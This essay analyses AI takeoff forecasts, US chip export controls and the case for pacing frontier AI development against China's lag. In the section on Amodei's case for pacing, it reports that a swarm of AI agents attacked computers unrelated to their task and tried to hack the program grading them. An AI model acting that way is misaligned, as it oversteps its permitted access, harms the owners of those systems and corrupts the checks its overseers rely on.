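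Anthropic's models were improving about 90% faster than before, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of that acceleration. If so, AI alone would account for an increase of about 70%. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), puts this five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

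In the November update, all the contributors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather use only AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The contributors' methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several use the same evidence from Anthropic, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The February date comes from the group's existing model, restricted to the simulations that match METR's findings, although such findings were very unlikely under that model.

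In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the study, argues that if training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, a doubling in speed requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress without more compute takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. After allowing for researchers using up the easy ideas sooner, she estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, while staff there report a 12-fold gain.

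Cotra thinks that if this acceleration compounds, the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But her argument also implies that the acceleration could fade, because as ideas become harder to find, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Other forecasters reacted more cautiously. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months but changed its view several times during the investigation.

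Ramez Naam thinks the early forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidy enough for a computer to score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests would predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so METR's results could still hold there even if he is right about OpenAI.

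The forecasts are also for different things:

| Source | What it forecasts | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| OpenAI, in The Indian Express | Automated AI researcher | A target of March 2028 |
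| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |

Halstead's dates are not directly comparable with the November ones, because an automated coder might arrive well before an AI that can choose good experiments. OpenAI's date is a target, and the company has not published a probability of meeting it. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

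### Four combinations of speed and date

The grid below combines the speed of takeoff with its date. "Early" means before China can make enough chips for its best-equipped project to match an American one, and "late" means after that. A fast takeoff takes about a year or less, while a slow one takes several years.

| Takeoff | Time lag | Capability gap | Position it supports | Whether chip controls help |
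|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | Grows, because China has fewer chips | Becomes very large within a year | The leader pulls away, at least for a time | Yes, most of all if they are already in force |
| Early and slow | Grows, then shrinks as Chinese chips arrive | Widens, then narrows | A fast follower catches up after a long delay | Yes, but for a limited time |
| Late and fast | Short if copying works, with either country in front | Large but brief, unless the leader uses it to stop its rival | A lead can run away, but it may be China's | Very little |
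| Late and slow | Short | Small | Wide adoption matters more than the best model | Hardly at all |

An early, fast takeoff is the best case for a lasting American lead, but theft could shrink that lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. In the earlier example, a rival with a quarter of the leader's chips trails by 22 months if it starts six months late. If it stole the model and started at the same time, it would still trail by about 16 months because it has fewer chips.

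If takeoff begins early but lasts into the 2030s, China could be short of chips at the start and have plenty by the end. AI might speed this up by helping Chinese engineers design chips and run factories. Halstead thinks that automating hardware research would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely, which would leave Chinese chipmakers less time to catch up. But several years could still be enough if they were already close.

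A late, fast takeoff is risky for the United States because the feedback from automated research could extend a Chinese lead as well as an American one. If the two countries had similar numbers of chips, a head start of a few months would matter a great deal for a short time, and electricity might determine which could expand faster.

In a late, slow takeoff, China could make better use of its factories. Graylin and colleagues describe its advantage in building robots as durable, but think the robots are held back by their software and training, the parts most exposed to the chip shortage. Plentiful Chinese chips would largely remove that obstacle. They also report that one Chinese firm has free access to health data on about 300 million patients a year, an advantage that export controls cannot affect.

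### What controls buy and what they may cost

Chip controls help the United States most if takeoff comes early, while China has no good substitute for American chips. They could hurt it most if takeoff comes late and they have pushed China to become self-sufficient sooner. In a hypothetical case without controls, China would keep buying American chips, and its best project would have half as many chips as the leading American one. With controls, the Chinese project would have only a quarter as many in 2028, but by 2033 Chinese chipmakers would supply enough for it to match the American project.

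| Policy | Time lag if takeoff comes in 2028 | Time lag if takeoff comes in 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 12 months | 12 months |
| Controls that speed up Chinese chipmaking | 22 months | 6 months |

In this example, the same policy adds ten months to the American lead in 2028 and takes six months off it in 2033. The numbers come from Forethought's equations and my assumptions about chips, which are only illustrative. The direction of the effect depends on whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking.

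Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten considers a version of this argument in which China ranks making its own chips about fifth among its national priorities, but would move it to first if the United States had a large lead. He finds this too convoluted, because it asks the United States to keep its lead small now to have a larger one later. He replies more fully to the related claim that selling China chips would stop it from learning to make its own. He argues that China is too committed to self-reliance for that, and would use American chips while it kept developing its own.

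The effect probably depends on what Washington restricts. Blocking finished chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic ones, which pays for Chinese factories to improve. Blocking chipmaking equipment makes it harder for those factories to improve, however much money they have. The AI Futures Project's late-2030s estimate assumes both. The November 2026 rule restricts access to finished chips, and the Hindustan Times reports that companies such as Tencent will probably spend much more on Chinese chips next year. Unless Washington also tightens the limits on equipment, the rule could help the United States in 2028 and hurt it in the 2030s.

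Graylin and colleagues cite critics who warn that successful Chinese workarounds become permanent, while Washington can always revise its controls. Graylin himself thinks the controls do hurt China, but that tightening them further will have less effect because Chinese companies have already reorganised to cope with the shortage.

The verdict depends most on the assumption that AI will take over AI research before about 2030. If this happens in 2027 or 2028, estimates of when China will have enough chips of its own could be wrong by two or three years without changing which side the takeoff favours. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of automation moved by about that much in 2026 alone. The early date depends heavily on whether Anthropic's gains on well-defined tasks carry over to open-ended research, and Naam's data from OpenAI and Google gives reason to doubt that they do.

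## Whether slowing down would cost the United States its lead

If AI takes over AI research in 2027 or 2028, American laboratories will probably be about half a year ahead of Chinese ones when it happens. They could use some of that time to test and secure each system before it helps to build the next. People who expect the lead to compound disagree about whether the laboratories could do this without losing the lead.

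David Sacks thinks the United States can't slow down without risking its lead. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the country is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Compounding AI progress would make each month count for more, because a leader that makes three years of normal progress in one year gives up three months' worth for every month it stops. President Trump has opposed slowing down on similar grounds, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

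Aschenbrenner used the same argument to call for a lead large enough to leave time for caution. He wrote in *Situational Awareness* that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". In his view, the greatest danger is a tight race in which both sides rush through an intelligence explosion and abandon caution because each fears the other will finish first.

Someone can consistently support extending the American lead now and using it to slow down later, but they must say when to slow down. Amodei suggested in 2025 that a country two years ahead could use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. In September 2026 he decided it was time to slow down, although the American lead was much shorter than two years.

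### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

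He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a great deal from studying them. He argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

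Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing progress without halting training. He wants independent evaluators to work inside each laboratory, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with China. He also wants tighter controls on chips and distillation, so that Beijing cannot use the slowdown to overtake the United States (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He accepts that the size of the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down on their own.

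*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could do both if the measures against China slow Chinese laboratories more than pacing slows American ones. That depends largely on how much Chinese progress comes from copying.

### Why a follower that drafts also slows down

If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese laboratories that get much of their progress from American models would have less to copy. ChinaTalk thinks this copying, or drafting, roughly halves China's lag. It argues that many people overlook this when they assume Chinese laboratories would carry on at the same speed and eventually take the lead.

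The catch-up model described earlier shows how far this helps. The follower's speed is:

follower's speed = speed of its own research + (*c* × gap)

Suppose the follower's own research runs at half the leader's normal speed, *c* is 1 and the gap is half a year of progress. The follower then moves at 0.5 from research plus 0.5 from copying, which matches the leader's speed of 1. If the leader slows to 0.75, the follower gains ground at first, but it slows too as the gap shrinks and there is less to copy. The gap settles at a quarter of a year of progress. At the leader's slower speed, that is a time lag of four months, down from six.

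The next table extends the example to leaders that have automated their research. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Case | Leader's speed | Speed of follower's own research | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader slows by a quarter | From 1 to 0.75 | 0.5 | Falls from 6 months to 4 |
| Leader slows by half | From 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | Shrinks towards zero |
| Leader stops using automated research, and the follower has none | From 3 to 1 | 0.5 | Settles at 6 months |
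| Leader stops using automated research, but the follower continues | From 3 to 1 | 1.5 | Disappears in about 17 months |

Chinese laboratories that advance by copying American work will stay behind only while the United States advances faster than they could through their own research. Once they have automated research that works well, they will no longer need American progress to keep advancing, and the United States will eventually fall behind if it gives up automated research. It would therefore be safer for the United States to slow down before China automates its research than afterwards.

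It is hard to measure how much open models from other countries depend on American ones. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, mtslive argued in *America First* that tools for controlling the pace of American AI would probably slow those models too, but was unsure how much of K3's ability came from American models.

### Limiting compute or automated research

ChinaTalk examined two ways of slowing down. Under the first, the government or AI companies would limit what goes into new models, for instance by capping compute or restricting the use of AI in AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase "a chunk of the US lead" but probably not all of it.

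A limit that halved American laboratories' compute would shorten the lead that compute alone gives them by only about a quarter, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. Their 16-fold advantage in compute over China would fall to eightfold. At recent growth rates, the resulting lead would fall from about 13 months to about 10.

How much of the actual lead would remain depends on how much distillation would help Chinese companies. If it still gained them 6.5 months, the American lead would fall from 6.5 months to a little over three. If it instead recovered half of the lead that compute provided, as it appears to do now, the American lead would fall only to about five months. The second assumption fits the drafting argument better, because a follower gains less from copying when the leader is less far ahead.

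A fixed ceiling on American compute would reduce the US lead more than a one-off cut. If American compute stopped growing while China's grew four- or fivefold a year, a 16-fold advantage would be gone in about two years. China is unlikely to get chips that fast while export controls hold, so the policy depends on enforcing those controls.

Restricting AI's role in AI research is riskier, because it gives up the advantage that is growing fastest. If METR is right that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, doing research without AI would slow the company's progress by more than a third. Chinese laboratories could keep using their own models, or American ones, for work that American researchers had to do by hand. American laboratories would be at a greater disadvantage as the models improved.

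A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, would be difficult to verify. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count the missiles those talks covered, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside American laboratories could help enforce a limit in the United States, but they could not show whether China was complying.

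### Holding finished models back for longer

Under ChinaTalk's second policy, laboratories would keep building models at full speed but test each one for longer before releasing it. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the true gap between American and Chinese models and might widen it.

Suppose drafting is worth about six months of progress to Chinese companies. If American laboratories held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. Copying would become harder, but American research would not slow down. In the catch-up model, *c* would fall and the lag would grow.

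To the public, the American lead would at first appear to shrink. Released Chinese models now trail released American ones by about seven months, so if American companies waited an extra six months to release theirs, the measured gap would fall to about one month. It would widen again as Chinese companies ran short of newer models to copy. Until then, anyone who judged the policy by public test scores would probably conclude that it had given China the lead.

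A delay also would not stop every kind of copying. Chan told VOA that distillation mostly helps with post-training, so a delay might do little to slow the large pre-training runs behind the next Chinese flagship models.

American companies would lose sales, though ChinaTalk argues that their customers would not necessarily turn to Chinese models. If the loss were large, the companies would have less money for chips, which would slow their research even though the policy was meant to leave it untouched.

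This policy's main weakness is that it does little about the danger that worries Amodei most. A longer wait before release protects the public from a flawed or easily misused product, but the laboratory can meanwhile use the unreleased model to build the next one. ChinaTalk itself says that delaying releases is not pacing, because capabilities would grow just as fast. It adds that governments could combine release delays with limits on compute or research, so that the delays would offset some of the lead lost to the limits.

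### What ordinary safety rules would cost

Most safety rules that American legislators have debated would slow AI far less than either policy. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the cost of bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills mainly require AI companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether a model could help cause mass casualties.

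Alexander estimates the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests models, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumes a company like OpenAI would spend $25 million on similar work. Training GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for likely future demands, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are.

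He concludes that the rules would make an American model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times. He estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, so the rules would set the United States back three to six days. If a cost he put at 1% were really 10%, the delay would be two weeks to a month. It would take about ten separate rules, each adding 10% to costs, to cause a delay of four to seven months and put most of the present lead at risk.

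By this estimate, chip policy matters far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. A proposal to let Nvidia sell China more advanced chips would have cut the ratio to about two.

He also thinks safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, which makes the models harder for Chinese spies to steal. Safety advocates also support tracking the location of chips, which would hinder smugglers. And light rules now might prevent a disaster that led Congress to impose much more burdensome ones.

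By his figures, disclosure and testing rules would delay progress by days, so "every month counts" is a poor argument against them. The figures don't show that Amodei's pacing would cause so little delay, because pacing slows progress deliberately.

### Whether China would slow down too

Beijing rejected Amodei's proposal, as did Washington. The state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's technology policy research, thinks China takes AI's risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Some Chinese commentators suspect a trick. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted in Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), said companies "all want others to slow down while they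 keep running".

Chinese regulators have slowed their own companies before. In 2023, companies held back models for three to six months while the government wrote rules for generative AI and processed the first approvals, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Most of the testing China requires today concerns political and social content, but regulators could impose new delays if a Chinese model were as good at hacking as Mythos.

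The New Indian Express describes a game-theory paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. Depending on the conditions, both pause, both race, or both would like to pause but fear that the other will not. In a fourth case, which the paper calls "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to catch up. In the model, Subversion ends if the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not if its chip supply is cut. A chip shortage can still slow the follower, so export controls could protect the lead without making China want to slow down.

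In the model, each side also has less reason to pause the more it expects to gain from winning, which suggests that talk of a decisive race makes agreement harder. For a similar reason, Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to threaten "throttling" to win a mutual deal.

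In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) still opposes stopping altogether. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if it is judged by whether China could push the frontier forward by itself after catching up.

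### What the 2026 pauses show

Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. OpenAI also paused some of its training during 2026.

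These pauses were too short and too partial to show whether slowing down costs the United States its lead. Google kept going and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so the American frontier could advance while Anthropic waited. Anthropic's delay to pre-training will not affect the published scores until its next model would otherwise have come out. Even then, a six-week change in China's lag will be hard to detect, because that lag has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023.

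Chinese companies also face new American limits on rented chips and stronger defences against distillation, so if their next models are late, nobody will be able to tell how much of the delay comes from having fewer American advances to copy. A better test would require several American laboratories to slow down together for many months while the rules on chips and distillation stayed the same.

### The price of a pause when the loop is strong

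Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successors (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research. Researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the amount of lost progress depends on how much better the new one is at research. At the new model's speed, a 90-day wait would lose 15 days of progress if the model makes research 20% faster, and 60 days if it makes research three times as fast.

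A complete stop would set a laboratory back further. Stopping for 90 days gives up three months of progress at the normal pace, but two and a half years' worth if research is moving ten times as fast. Continuing at that speed would also be dangerous, because the AI would advance by the same two and a half years' worth in the time people needed to examine the last model. Bauschard questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

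In calendar time, a follower on the same path gains at most 90 days from a 90-day pause, however fast the leader was moving. A leader six months ahead could therefore pause once and still be three months ahead, but a second 90-day pause would erase the rest of its lead unless the follower slowed too. A follower that had already stolen the leader's automated researcher could take the lead during the first pause.
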